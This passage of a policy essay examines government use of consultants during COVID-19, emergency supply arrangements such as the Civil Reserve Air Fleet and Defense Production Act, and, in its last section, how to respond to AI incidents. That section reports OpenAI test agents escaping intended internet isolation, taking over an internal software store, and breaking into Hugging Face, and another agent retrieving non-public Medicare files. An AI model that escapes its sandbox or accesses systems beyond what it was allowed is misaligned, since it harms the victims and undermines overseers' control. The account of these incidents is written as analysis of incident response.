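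In the first week of May, the prime minister asked Dido Harding, who chaired a health service regulator, to run the new service. The government had already decided to launch it by the end of the month.

The government did not record its reasons for the design of England's test and trace service until September 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020). That spring, officials had considered using civil servants and government call centers to trace contacts but decided this was not feasible. The auditors found no evidence that officials had asked whether local councils, which had experience of tracing, could supply the callers. The government budgeted up to £720 million for call handlers from two outsourcing companies, Serco and Sitel.

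An internal government review of 15 other countries found that some had used private firms to expand testing, but none had done so to expand tracing. Those countries had generally built on existing public health teams for tracing. England needed tracers unusually fast, but the comparison weakens the argument that it had no alternative to private firms.

Test and Trace's consultants worked in its central organization, which was short of people for data, digital, operations and project management jobs. Critics of the service often discuss them together with Serco and Sitel's callers, who were not consultants.

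### What Test and Trace spent

Test and Trace had a two-year budget of £37 billion, which is often misreported as its cost. In 2020–21 it spent £13.5 billion of a £22.2 billion budget, according to unaudited figures in the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021). It spent £10.4 billion on testing and £0.9 billion on tracing. The service underspent mainly because demand for tests in early 2021 was lower than it had expected.

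NHS Test and Trace spent about £195 million on consultancy that year, or 1.4 percent of its total spending. That was still almost four times the £52 million it spent on permanent and seconded staff, according to Computer Weekly's *PAC report slams reliance on consulting at NHS Test and Trace*. It spent another £372 million on agency and contract workers.

Deloitte was by far the largest consultancy involved in NHS Test and Trace. Dunton (2021) reported in *NHS Test and Trace still 'heavily reliant' on consultants, NAO says* that Deloitte had contracts worth £298 million, of which the service had spent £174 million by March 2021. About 900 Deloitte staff were working there in January 2021.

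Consultants on NHS Test and Trace cost about £1,100 a day on average, and the most expensive cost £6,624, according to *MPs question return on DHSC's 'staggering' £37bn NHS Test and Trace programme* (Dunton, 2021). At the average rate, one consultant would cost about £240,000 for a working year of 220 days. The Jersey Evening Post reported that officials told MPs the firms had lowered their usual fees. Sturdy argues that rates should have fallen anyway, because the pandemic had left consultancies short of other work.

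The service promised in November 2020 to use fewer consultants, but their number went on rising for several months.

| Date | Consultants at Test and Trace or its successor |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2,164 |
| February 2021 | 2,586 (peak) |
| April 2021 | 2,239 |
| January 2022 | 1,476 |
| May 2022 | 580 |

The peak and the 2022 figures come from a letter to MPs by the UK Health Security Agency (2022), which absorbed Test and Trace in October 2021. The letter put consultancy spending at £145 million in 2020–21, £50 million less than the auditors' estimate, and at £317 million the following year. The agency said spending peaked later than consultant numbers because invoices arrived late.

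### Why the consultants stayed

In April 2021 consultants still made up 45 percent of the central staff. Harding told MPs that she could not simply remove them, because she needed permanent civil servants to take over their jobs. Trendall (2021) reported in *Test and trace* that by the end of May the service had run 523 recruitment campaigns for 1,894 posts, and that 196 of the campaigns had hired nobody. The service blamed scarce skills, low civil service pay and uncertainty about its merger into the new agency.

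This is fairly good evidence for one part of the cycle. Once consultants held the key jobs, the government depended on them to keep the service running while it looked for replacements. But the number of consultants fell 78 percent from its peak within fifteen months, so the dependence was not permanent. The agency expected to keep about 100 technology specialists into 2023. Headcounts don't measure how much the departing consultants had taught their replacements.

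Emergency purchasing also lasted longer than officials had suggested. They told MPs in January 2021 that they were making fewer awards without competition. Yet the value of contracts awarded under emergency rules rose from £1.1 billion in April to June 2020 to £2.6 billion in January to March 2021. One contract for self-tests accounted for £1.9 billion of the £2.6 billion, and the service said that only one supplier had regulatory approval.

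The government used direct awards well beyond Test and Trace. The Political Quarterly's *How Covid Changed Relations Between the UK Government and Private Providers* counts 1,301 direct awards among 1,644 pandemic contracts in the first six months. It argues that the practice deepened the state's dependence on its suppliers and will leave it little choice but to use them in a similar emergency.

### Did Test and Trace work?

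The service struggled at first and then improved. Between May and early November 2020, it reached 66 percent of the close contacts it knew about, short of the minimum of 80 percent that scientific advisers wanted. From December 2020 to April 2021, it reached between 84 and 94 percent. The share of people who got their results within 24 hours of an in-person laboratory test in the community was as low as 17 percent in December 2020, but reached 90 percent by the end of April 2021.

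The service also paid for a lot of capacity it didn't use. Between November 2020 and May 2021, call center staff worked for between 11 and 49 percent of their paid hours, below the service's own target of 50 percent. That target already allowed for some slack, which is sensible when nobody can predict the next wave of infections.

The Public Accounts Committee concluded in October 2021 that Test and Trace had "not achieved its main objective" of breaking chains of transmission and helping people return to normal life, according to WiredGov. The country had gone through two more lockdowns since the end of October 2020. In November 2026 the official Covid inquiry called the system "extremely effective" once established, but blamed its poor start on a lack of planning and a failure to work with local authorities and existing laboratories, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government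 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds*.

The two verdicts partly reflect different standards. MPs judged the service against the promise of avoiding another lockdown, which even a perfectly run service might not have achieved. The service estimated, using its own model, that testing, tracing and self-isolation together cut the rate at which the virus spread by 18 to 33 percent in October 2020. Most of that reduction came from people isolating when symptoms began, which some would have done without a tracing service.

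Many of the problems had little to do with consultants. In surveys, only 43 percent of people with symptoms said they fully followed self-isolation rules. The Institute for Government's *Gaps in policy, not just operational failings, are the problem with Covid* argues that ministers' main error was ignoring gaps in policy, not overspending. A more capable civil service might have noticed those gaps sooner, but ministers would still have had to agree to fill them.

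### France and Canada

A French Senate inquiry reported in March 2022 that ministries' spending on consultancy had risen from €379 million in 2018 to €894 million in 2021. Pandemic work accounted for about €41 million of the state's orders, and McKinsey received about €12 million, mostly for helping to organize the vaccination campaign. The senators objected that consultants had worked out of public view and sometimes put the government's logo on documents they had written. Ministers replied that elected politicians had made the decisions.

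That reply is reasonable, but whoever prepares the options also influences the choice. If a consultant's paper looks like a civil servant's, a minister or member of parliament reading it later can't take the author's interests into account.

Canada's most thoroughly documented failure involved ArriveCAN, an app travelers used to submit health information at the border. In February 2024 Auditor General Karen Hogan estimated its cost at C$59.5 million, but the border agency's records were too poor for her to establish the exact figure. GC Strategies, a small staffing firm, received about C$19 million. It also helped set the requirements for a later C$25 million contract, which it then won.

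Hogan found that outside workers on the app cost an average of C$1,090 a day, compared with C$675 for equivalent public servants. She also found little evidence that the agency had tested some updates before releasing them. One of those updates, in June 2022, wrongly told about 10,000 travelers to quarantine.

GC Strategies supplied technology workers, not management consulting, but the case shows why supervision matters more than who does the work. Hiring programmers for an urgent app is ordinary surge staffing. The agency got into trouble because it let the company shape a contract the company wanted, and kept too few records to check what it had paid for.

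### The argument of *The Big Con*

The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington developed the broadest version of the hollowing-out argument in their 2023 book *The Big Con*. They argue that organizations learn by doing, so a government that contracts out a task loses the experience of doing it and becomes worse at choosing, instructing and checking contractors. Consultancies benefit because clients pay for confidence and reputation as much as for results, and can rarely tell how much a consultant's advice contributed. The firms may also advise both a government and the companies it regulates, and may bear little of the cost if a project fails.

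Mazzucato and Collington want governments to rebuild their own expertise, require consulting firms to disclose conflicts of interest, and write contracts so that officials learn from the work. They don't want governments to stop using consultants altogether.

Researchers who compared India, Australia, Britain, Germany and Canada found a similar trend during the pandemic, despite the countries' quite different political systems. Governments wanted advice quickly, consulting firms wanted to expand their markets, and the firms moved from advising into running core administrative functions. The comparison doesn't measure whether the countries that used more consultants handled the pandemic worse.

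Sturdy accepts that hollowing out happens but doubts that it fully explains why governments use consultants. Research has found that organizations with more managers use more consultants, the opposite of what one would expect if consultants merely replaced missing staff. He thinks officials have developed a habit of hiring consultants, encouraged by firms' brands, personal connections and deference to the private sector. Consultancies reinforce this habit by promoting people who sell further work. If Sturdy is right, hiring more civil servants would not be enough to reduce spending on consultants.

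### Consultancy and hospital efficiency

*The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, over four years from 2009–10. Trusts that spent more on management consultancy tended to be less efficient, even after allowing for other differences between them.

The study is better evidence than a collection of failed projects because it includes trusts where nothing went obviously wrong. But struggling trusts are more likely to hire consultants, and statistical controls may not fully correct for this. Some advice may also take more than four years to show results, or may improve patients' care without lowering costs. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that consultants generally make hospitals more efficient, but weaker reason to think they make them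 less efficient.

It also provides little evidence about emergencies, because a hospital that hires a firm to redesign its services can usually wait, whereas Test and Trace had to open within weeks.

### The case for hiring consultants

Keeping enough permanent staff for a rare peak would be expensive. A reserve of 2,500 specialists at £80,000 each, for example, would have cost the British government £200 million a year, or £6 billion over thirty years. The consultants at Test and Trace and its successor cost £462 million over two years, according to the agency's figures. If a pandemic of this size comes once in thirty years, hiring consultants at £1,100 a day is much cheaper.

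But a government could keep a much smaller group to plan and supervise. A hundred people would cost £8 million a year on the same assumptions, or £240 million over thirty years. They would pay for themselves if they prevented waste equal to 2 percent of what Test and Trace spent in 2020–21. They could also have known in advance which councils and laboratories could help. The inquiry found that ministers did not know this.

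Defenders of the firms can also point out that governments chose to buy their services. Nobody forced England to build a national call center, and consultants did not stop officials from calling the councils. This weakens the claim that consultancies had structural power like that of large banks. It defends the arrangement less convincingly, because a government may choose consultants because earlier cuts have left it with poor alternatives.

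Nobody has measured what the response would have been without consultants. Comparing England with Scotland, where the health service did most of the contact tracing, is difficult. Harding told MPs that Scotland counted a contact as traced once the service had sent a text message, while England waited for a reply. Even with matching data, the consultants' effect would be hard to separate from differences in geography, timing and public compliance.

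### Rebuilding capacity since the pandemic

The British government published a guide to buying consultancy and set up its own consulting unit, but in 2023 it closed the unit and removed a cap on consultants' fees. A new government tightened the rules in November 2024, and ministers must now approve consultancy contracts worth more than £600,000 or lasting longer than nine months. The government aimed to save £550 million in 2024–25 and £680 million in 2025–26.

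Australia created an in-house consulting service in 2023. Before the May 2025 election, its government promised to save another A$6.4 billion, partly by spending less on consultants and contractors. In Canada, Auditor General Karen Hogan reported in June 2025 that federal bodies had awarded GC Strategies 106 contracts worth up to C$92.7 million since 2015 and had paid it about C$64.5 million. The government banned the firm from federal contracts for seven years.

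Most of these figures are targets for spending less, which is easier than rebuilding capacity. A department can meet a savings target by dropping projects or by reclassifying consultants as contractors. In March 2025 the British government also told departments to cut their administrative costs by 15 percent by the end of the decade. If departments do this by losing data specialists and project managers, they will be short of the kinds of staff that Test and Trace struggled to recruit.

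## Airlift reserves, priority orders and other arrangements made before a crisis

A government that can't afford to keep staff and equipment ready for a rare emergency can arrange in advance what firms will supply. The United States does this in two main ways, both dating from the Korean War. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise aircraft and crews by contract in return for ordinary government business. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can order firms to serve it ahead of their other customers, even if they haven't agreed to beforehand.

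### How the reserve fleet works

In a large war the military has to move far more troops than in peacetime, and ordinary airliners can carry most of them. If the military bought enough aircraft of its own for such a war, many would sit idle for years.

An airline joins the fleet by signing a contract with the military's Air Mobility Command and pledging specific aircraft, with at least four complete crews for each. Passenger airlines with long-range jets have generally had to pledge at least 40 percent of their suitable aircraft. The military also inspects these airlines, and its inspections became much stricter after a charter flight crashed at Gander, Newfoundland, in December 1985, killing 248 American soldiers.

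In return, the law largely reserves the military's peacetime charter flights for members. Members can also compete to sell discounted tickets for officials' routine travel. An airline that ignored a call would break its contract and risk losing this business. American regulators had similar leverage over Wells Fargo in 2008, because the bank earned all its money in the United States.

The commander of US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, can activate the fleet in three stages with the Secretary of Defense's approval:

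| Stage | Intended for |
|---|---|
| I | A regional crisis or disaster relief |
| II | A major regional war |
| III | National mobilization |

Each stage calls on more aircraft than the one before. Once the military assigns a mission, the airline has 24 to 48 hours to get the aircraft ready. The airline provides the crews and mechanics, and the government pays for each flight. Membership changes from month to month, but in the early 2020s the fleet had roughly 450 aircraft from about two dozen airlines.

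### The activations of 1990–91, 2003 and 2021

| Activation | Stage | What the airlines supplied | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, August 1990 – May 1991 | I, then II | 38 aircraft at first, more from January 1991 | Insurance, lost customers, crews who were also reservists |
| Iraq War, February – June 2003 | I, passenger aircraft only | About 50 aircraft, which carried some 250,000 troops | Doubts about the incentives to join |
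| Evacuation of Afghanistan, August 2021 | I | 18 aircraft | Late call, no flights into Kabul |

In the Gulf War, the government activated the reserve fleet for the first time in almost forty years. Civilian airlines carried more than 60 percent of the passengers and about a quarter of the air cargo, so the design worked. But commercial insurers would not cover flights into a war zone on normal terms, and GAO later warned that the government's insurance fund held too little to replace a single large jet. Airlines also worried that competitors outside the fleet would take their customers while their aircraft were away. And some of the pilots the airlines were counting on were also military reservists, whom the armed forces had called up to fly military aircraft.

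In the 1990s the government made membership in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet more attractive by linking it to contracts for government officials' air travel. GAO judged in December 2002 that the fleet could respond as planned but that the incentives might need revamping. Two months later the Pentagon activated passenger aircraft from the fleet for the Iraq war. It did not activate cargo aircraft, because airlines had volunteered enough of them.

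The incentives depend on how much the military flies. One of the main troop carriers, ATA Airlines, shut down in April 2008 after losing a key military charter contract. In 2013 GAO found that for years the Pentagon had flown its own aircraft more than training required, taking work that could have gone to the airlines.

The 2021 activation was much smaller. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15, and on August 20 flights out of the city stopped for several hours because the American base in Qatar had no room for more evacuees. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin activated the fleet two days later. The airliners carried evacuees onward from bases in the Gulf and Europe, which freed military aircraft to fly in and out of Kabul, where airliners would have been vulnerable. Activating the fleet earlier might have prevented some of the crowding, but the airlines had no control over the timing.

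### Rated orders and allocations

The Defense Production Act became law in September 1950. Its emergency powers fall under three titles, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III covers money to expand production, and Title VII covers various other powers, including voluntary agreements between competitors.

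A priority-rated order under Title I works as follows:

- An authorized agency marks its order "DO" or, for the most urgent needs, "DX," and states a delivery date.
- The firm must accept the order, with some exceptions, and reschedule other work if necessary. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated ones.
- The firm passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so that a maker of valves or filters also has to give the order priority.

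The law protects a firm from claims by other customers whose orders it delays to fill a priority order. A firm that willfully disobeys a priority order commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Rules that the Interior Department issued in December 2026 for energy supplies generally give a firm 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, but only two days for certain emergency orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

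The standard rules let a firm refuse a rated order if it doesn't supply the item or if the government won't meet its usual terms of sale. The firm must also refuse a delivery date it cannot meet, and offer the earliest date it can. A rating therefore puts the government's order ahead of others but doesn't increase the factory's capacity. During the pandemic, GAO found that officials had put ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. The Serum Institute of India complained the following spring that American priorities were keeping it from getting materials for its own vaccines.

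Allocation goes further than priority ratings by letting the government direct how firms distribute scarce materials. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing serious hardship. Agencies use allocation much less often than priority ratings.

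### Money for production and agreements between competitors

Under Title III, the government can pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In April 2020, for example, the Pentagon gave Puritan Medical Products, a company in Maine, $75.5 million to increase its output of testing swabs from 20 million to 40 million a month. Puritan already knew how to make swabs and had customers for them.

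Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 2021 pandemic law supplied $10 billion of that. In March 2020, Congress had given $1 billion to the Pentagon, which spent most of it on support for defense manufacturers instead of on medical supplies.

Such diversions are a risk whenever the purpose of the money is vague. A 2025 law provided another $1 billion with no instructions beyond those in the Act itself. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration used this money for energy projects, including $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal plants. The administration announced some of them alongside Republican candidates in close races. Expanding supply before a shortage is a legitimate use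 of Title III, and electricity can matter to national defense. But money spent on these projects won't be available for a different emergency.

Competitors who meet to divide up production could face antitrust lawsuits, so the Act gives them a legal defense for actions they take under an approved voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Shipping companies have had such an agreement since 1997, and under it they pledge vessels in three stages, much as airlines pledge aircraft.

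New agreements can take months to set up, which is a good reason to prepare them before a crisis. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement on medical supplies took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared an emergency. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the same power for weapons makers because the war with Iran had used up many missiles. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official, Michael Cadenazzi, who had been working on an agreement since about September.

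### The Act's expiry date

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which covered most of the Gulf War, and again from October to November 2025. The reserve fleet could keep flying during the first lapse because the airlines had signed contracts.

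In early December 2026, the Defense Production Act was in force but due to expire on December 11. The law that ended its 2025 lapse had extended it to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense act then extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A temporary funding bill, H.R. 6500, replaced that date with December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

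Another short extension of the Act seemed likely. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office had asked Congress to prepare temporary funding through March 31, 2027. But a funding bill doesn't automatically renew the Act, so Congress would have to include a clause renewing it, as it did in September.

A separate bill would extend the powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The House bill would also let a president use Title I only after declaring a national emergency or a natural disaster, or after the health secretary determines that there is a public health emergency. This would limit routine use but might delay an order in the early days of a crisis, before officials have taken any of these steps.

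If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government could no longer use it to issue new rated orders, which firms can't refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections that would remain, including the provisions on voluntary agreements and on protecting firms that obey an order.

### General Motors and Ventec

The best-known order of the pandemic was for ventilators. Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle, had a working ventilator but could build only a few hundred a month. On March 20, 2020, it announced that it would work with General Motors (GM), which had never made ventilators but had factories, workers and hundreds of suppliers. The two firms were soon discussing a government contract for up to 80,000 ventilators for more than $1 billion, and officials hesitated over the price.

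On March 27 the companies announced that they would build ventilators at a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Later that day Trump accused GM of wasting time and ordered his health secretary to use the Act to make the company accept a contract. The health department signed one on April 8.

| Term | GM's contract |
|---|---|
| Value | $489.4 million |
| Number of ventilators | 30,000, or about $16,300 each |
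| First deadline | 6,132 by June 1, 2020 |
| Final deadline | All 30,000 by the end of August 2020 |

GM shipped its first ventilators in mid-April and finished the order around the end of August, on schedule.

Trump's order probably had little effect on GM's willingness to take part, because the company had already chosen a factory and started lining up parts. The disagreement was about price and quantity. The order may have ended it sooner, though the parties might have reached a deal by April 8 anyway. The priority rating on the contract was perhaps more useful, because it gave GM a legal claim on parts that other manufacturers also wanted.

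Other ventilator makers also signed large contracts that April without such a public fight. Ford and General Electric agreed to produce 50,000 simpler machines for $336 million, or about $6,700 each. Philips agreed to supply 43,000 for $646.7 million. The government canceled most of the Philips order that August, after 12,300 machines, because doctors were putting fewer patients on ventilators than they had expected. A House subcommittee had also accused officials of overpaying. Much of the new supply ended up in the national stockpile. The orders protected the country against a worse outbreak, but most of the machines were built after the main need that spring had passed.

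### The ventilators that should already have existed

The government had foreseen the ventilator shortage. In 2010 BARDA, its emergency medicine agency, hired a small Californian firm, Newport Medical Instruments, to design a ventilator costing less than $3,000. The government planned to buy up to 40,000 for the stockpile.

A much larger company, Covidien, bought Newport in 2012. Two years later it asked to leave the contract, saying the project was not profitable enough. Some officials and competitors suspected that Covidien did not want a cheap machine to compete with its own. Covidien denied this. BARDA then started again with Philips. In September 2019 the government ordered 10,000 ventilators at $3,280 each, but none had arrived when the pandemic began. A few months later it agreed to pay Philips about $15,000 each for a different model.

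The project failed even though officials had the foresight to describe the product and set a price. They relied on one small supplier, and its new owner, Covidien, had little to lose by giving up the work. Covidien considered the project a distraction, whereas an airline that leaves the reserve fleet gives up business it wants.

### What GAO found about pandemic use

The Pentagon puts priority ratings on roughly 300,000 orders in an ordinary year, so its buyers and suppliers know the procedure well. FEMA and the health department, which led the pandemic response, had much less practice. They had occasionally used the Defense Production Act after disasters, but never to buy medical supplies on this scale while every state and most other countries wanted them too.

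In November 2020 GAO examined how the agencies had used the Act and related powers to get medical supplies. It found that the public couldn't easily see what they had spent the money on, and that the health department still needed to work out how to use these powers to prevent future shortages. A year later GAO reported that the agencies were taking steps to improve, partly by using what they had learned.

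GAO's work suggests that the Act helped agencies get supplies, but that they had to learn to use it during the emergency. It can't show how many more masks or ventilators a better-prepared health department would have obtained in March 2020, when every country was short of them and no legal power could have produced them immediately.

### Emergent BioSolutions and the reserved factory

The government had also arranged vaccine capacity years ahead. In 2012 it chose three partners to build or expand plants that could switch to emergency production. One was Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of the government's anthrax vaccine. Emergent received a contract worth about $163 million for its Bayview plant in Baltimore. In June 2020 the government reserved space there and paid for improvements under a $628 million order.

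Bayview had little experience making vaccines in the quantities the country needed. It had to hire many new workers quickly and make two vaccines at once, for J&J and AstraZeneca. In June 2020 an Operation Warp Speed official visited the plant and warned that it had too few trained staff and problems with quality control. The government went ahead, partly because it had few alternatives.

In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated J&J's at Emergent's plant. The FDA stopped production in April after inspectors found poor cleaning and training, and the government put J&J in charge of making its own vaccine there. Production resumed in late July, and the government ended its contract with Emergent that November. Congressional investigators later estimated that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had been lost, compared with 15 million in the first reports. The government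 had also paid Emergent to reserve capacity during months when the plant produced nothing usable.

Another of the 2012 arrangements went better, though for flu rather than COVID-19. A plant in Holly Springs, North Carolina, now run by the vaccine maker Seqirus, produces flu vaccine every year, so its staff stay in practice and regulators inspect a process that is in use. But annual production keeps the plant ready only for the kind of vaccine it was built to make, and it did not become a major source of COVID-19 vaccine.

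Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded during the 2009 flu pandemic, then laid off workers when hospitals went back to cheaper imports. In January 2020 it still had four unused production lines, but not the workers or customers for them. Its co-owner offered to restart the lines, which he said could make about 1.7 million high-grade masks a week, but the government didn't take up the offer at the time.

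### Conditions for a successful arrangement

These cases suggest that a standing arrangement is more likely to work if officials can specify the need beforehand, several firms can meet it, the capacity is in regular use, and everyone practices. The table applies these conditions to the main examples and to the well-containment companies that oil firms set up after the Macondo blowout.

| Arrangement | Need specified in advance | Several suppliers | Capacity in regular use | Practiced | Result |
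|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through charters | Aircraft arrived each time |
| Cheap ventilators, 2010–20 | Yes | No | No | No | None ready for the pandemic |
| Emergent's Bayview plant | Partly | Few | Little | Not at full scale | Contamination and a shutdown |
| GM and Ventec | No | Yes | Yes | No | 30,000 ventilators in five months |
| Well-containment companies | Yes | Two | Partly | Yes, in drills | No test on a blowout as large as Macondo |

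Specifying the need matters because a firm can only promise to supply what someone can describe. The military knows fairly well how many aircraft seats it might need to move troops. In 2012 nobody knew which virus would cause the next pandemic or what kind of vaccine would work, so the government bought flexible factory space, which is harder to test.

Having several suppliers limits the damage when one fails and gives the government better alternatives when it negotiates. If one airline goes bankrupt, as ATA did, others can take over its flights. BARDA relied on Newport alone, so it had to start again when Newport's new owner lost interest.

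Regular use is probably the most important condition. It keeps skills fresh and reveals faults, and customers help pay for it. GM and Ventec satisfied almost none of the other conditions on their own, since nobody had planned for a carmaker to produce ventilators. But Ventec already sold its ventilator, and GM ran assembly lines and managed suppliers every day. They may have been lucky that ventilators are assembled from parts, because a car plant would have been little help in making a vaccine.

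Practice can partly substitute for regular use, as it does for emergency equipment. Governments also find it the easiest condition to neglect, because canceling a drill saves money now and causes no visible harm until an emergency.

These cases are few and differ in many other ways. The reserve fleet also had an easier task than the vaccine plants, because airlines carry troops much as they carry tourists. Governments facing a new disease may have to pay for arrangements that meet only some of the conditions and accept that more of them will fail.

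### Orders for aircraft and orders for advice

Much of the help governments have needed in emergencies is expert judgment, such as whether a trust company is solvent or a sealed well will hold. The arrangements that secure aircraft and supplies work much less well for securing this judgment. Title I of the Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods but excludes contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to conscript a company's engineers. It is less clear how far the government could force a firm to provide a service on terms the firm rejects. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic also raised this question.

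Even if the government ordered a company to give its honest opinion, officials couldn't easily check that it had complied. They can see whether an aircraft has arrived with a crew. But when an engineer says that a repair has a 60 percent chance of success, they can't easily tell whether she really thinks it is 30 percent. A failed repair doesn't prove that she misled them, because her estimate also implied a 40 percent chance of failure.

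Penalties deter less when a breach is hard to prove. If a firm would gain $5 million by ignoring an order, a $20 million penalty would deter it if it were certain to be caught. With only a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty falls to $2 million, which is less than the gain. The penalty would then have to exceed $50 million to deter the firm. If the breach involved bad advice, a prosecutor would also have to show that the firm gave it on purpose.

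Harsh penalties could even make advice worse. An expert who fears punishment for being wrong may recommend whatever is easiest to defend, or add so many warnings that officials learn little. In the Macondo response, BP's competitors worried about being sued over their suggestions. Airlines similarly worry about losing aircraft in a war zone, but government insurance can largely address that concern. Insuring advisers against lawsuits would remove one reason for caution, but it would not give them an incentive to be frank.

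A firm that advises the government is also harder to replace than one that supplies aircraft. If one company's airliner doesn't turn up, the military can use another's. An outside expert may know the technology but not the particular well, bank or production line, and often only the firm has the data the expert would need.

A government can still order a firm to provide the parts of its advice that officials can check. It can demand records, instrument readings and access to meetings, as federal officials eventually did with BP. It can also ask for written estimates, with a range and the reasons for it, and compare them with what happens. Over many forecasts, officials will easily recognize a firm that always predicts success. But this requires a relationship that starts well before the emergency and officials who understand the firm's answers.

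The Defense Production Act also lets the government set up a volunteer pool of industry executives it can call into public service. These executives would give advice from inside the government, where officials could question them every day, but they would have the same conflicts of interest as the financiers and vaccine executives it recruited in 2008 and 2020.

Cadenazzi told an audience in June 2026 that he wanted weapons makers to provide "their best advice from the industrial side." He chose a voluntary agreement, which makes sense because the government can't order companies to be frank. The agreement protects the companies from antitrust claims, but each will still be talking in front of its competitors and its largest customer.

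## Responding to an AI incident when the developer holds the evidence

In an emergency involving an AI system, officials would need a lot of frank advice, mostly from the company that built it. The newest systems often work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers without a person approving each action. If an agent does damage, its developer usually has the fullest record of what happened and may also be to blame, as BP was for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

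Responding to an AI incident involves noticing it, tracing it to a particular model, containing it, finding the cause, and deciding when normal work can resume. No single party has everything these five steps require.

| Step | What responders need | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Activity logs from the attacked computers, alarms in the agents' own environment | Victim and developer, sometimes a cloud provider |
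| Tracing | Network addresses and account details, matched with records of what the developer's models were doing | Victim and service providers have one half, the developer the other |
| Containing | Control of the attacked computers, the agents' accounts, and the servers and weights that run the model | Victim, service providers and developer, each for its own systems |
| Finding the cause | Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, training records, the model itself | Developer |
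| Resuming | Test results for the repairs, authority to approve a restart | Developer, unless a law gives a regulator a say |

A government can legally demand records or seize equipment, but unless it is the victim, it starts with almost none of the evidence.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents running on its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it anyway. From July 11 to 13 they broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

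Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August 26 technical report together give a fairly full record of who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | Responders trace a security alert to a running test, and on-call staff decide it can continue | |
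| July 5–7 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software store, rebuild it, and resume testing | |
| July 13–16 | | Detects and removes the intruders, then announces the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was involved |
| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| July 19 | Gets an alert about its own systems but sees no connection | |
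| July 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and reports them | Replies that it has already replaced two of them, and that an OpenAI server appears in its own evidence |
| July 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |

On July 17, four days after its own agents' attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

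### The Medicare files

An incident in Australia did less damage but took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19 in Australia (still June 18 in the United States), the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

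| Australian date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files, and nobody notices | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
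| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

The email came 83 days after the breach, or 84 if the breach is dated in American time and the email in Australian time.

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to search through billions of old training and test runs. That explains why it didn't find the breach until August, but not why it took another 29 days to report it, or why it then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's delay, but his government took another nine days to pass the message from that inbox to his office, and its systems had never detected the breach. He said the investigation would also examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

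The delay seems to have done little harm this time. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor," as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. In November the government accepted a review that recommended compulsory reporting. Until a law requires it, companies can choose whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

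### Detecting an attack and tracing it to a model

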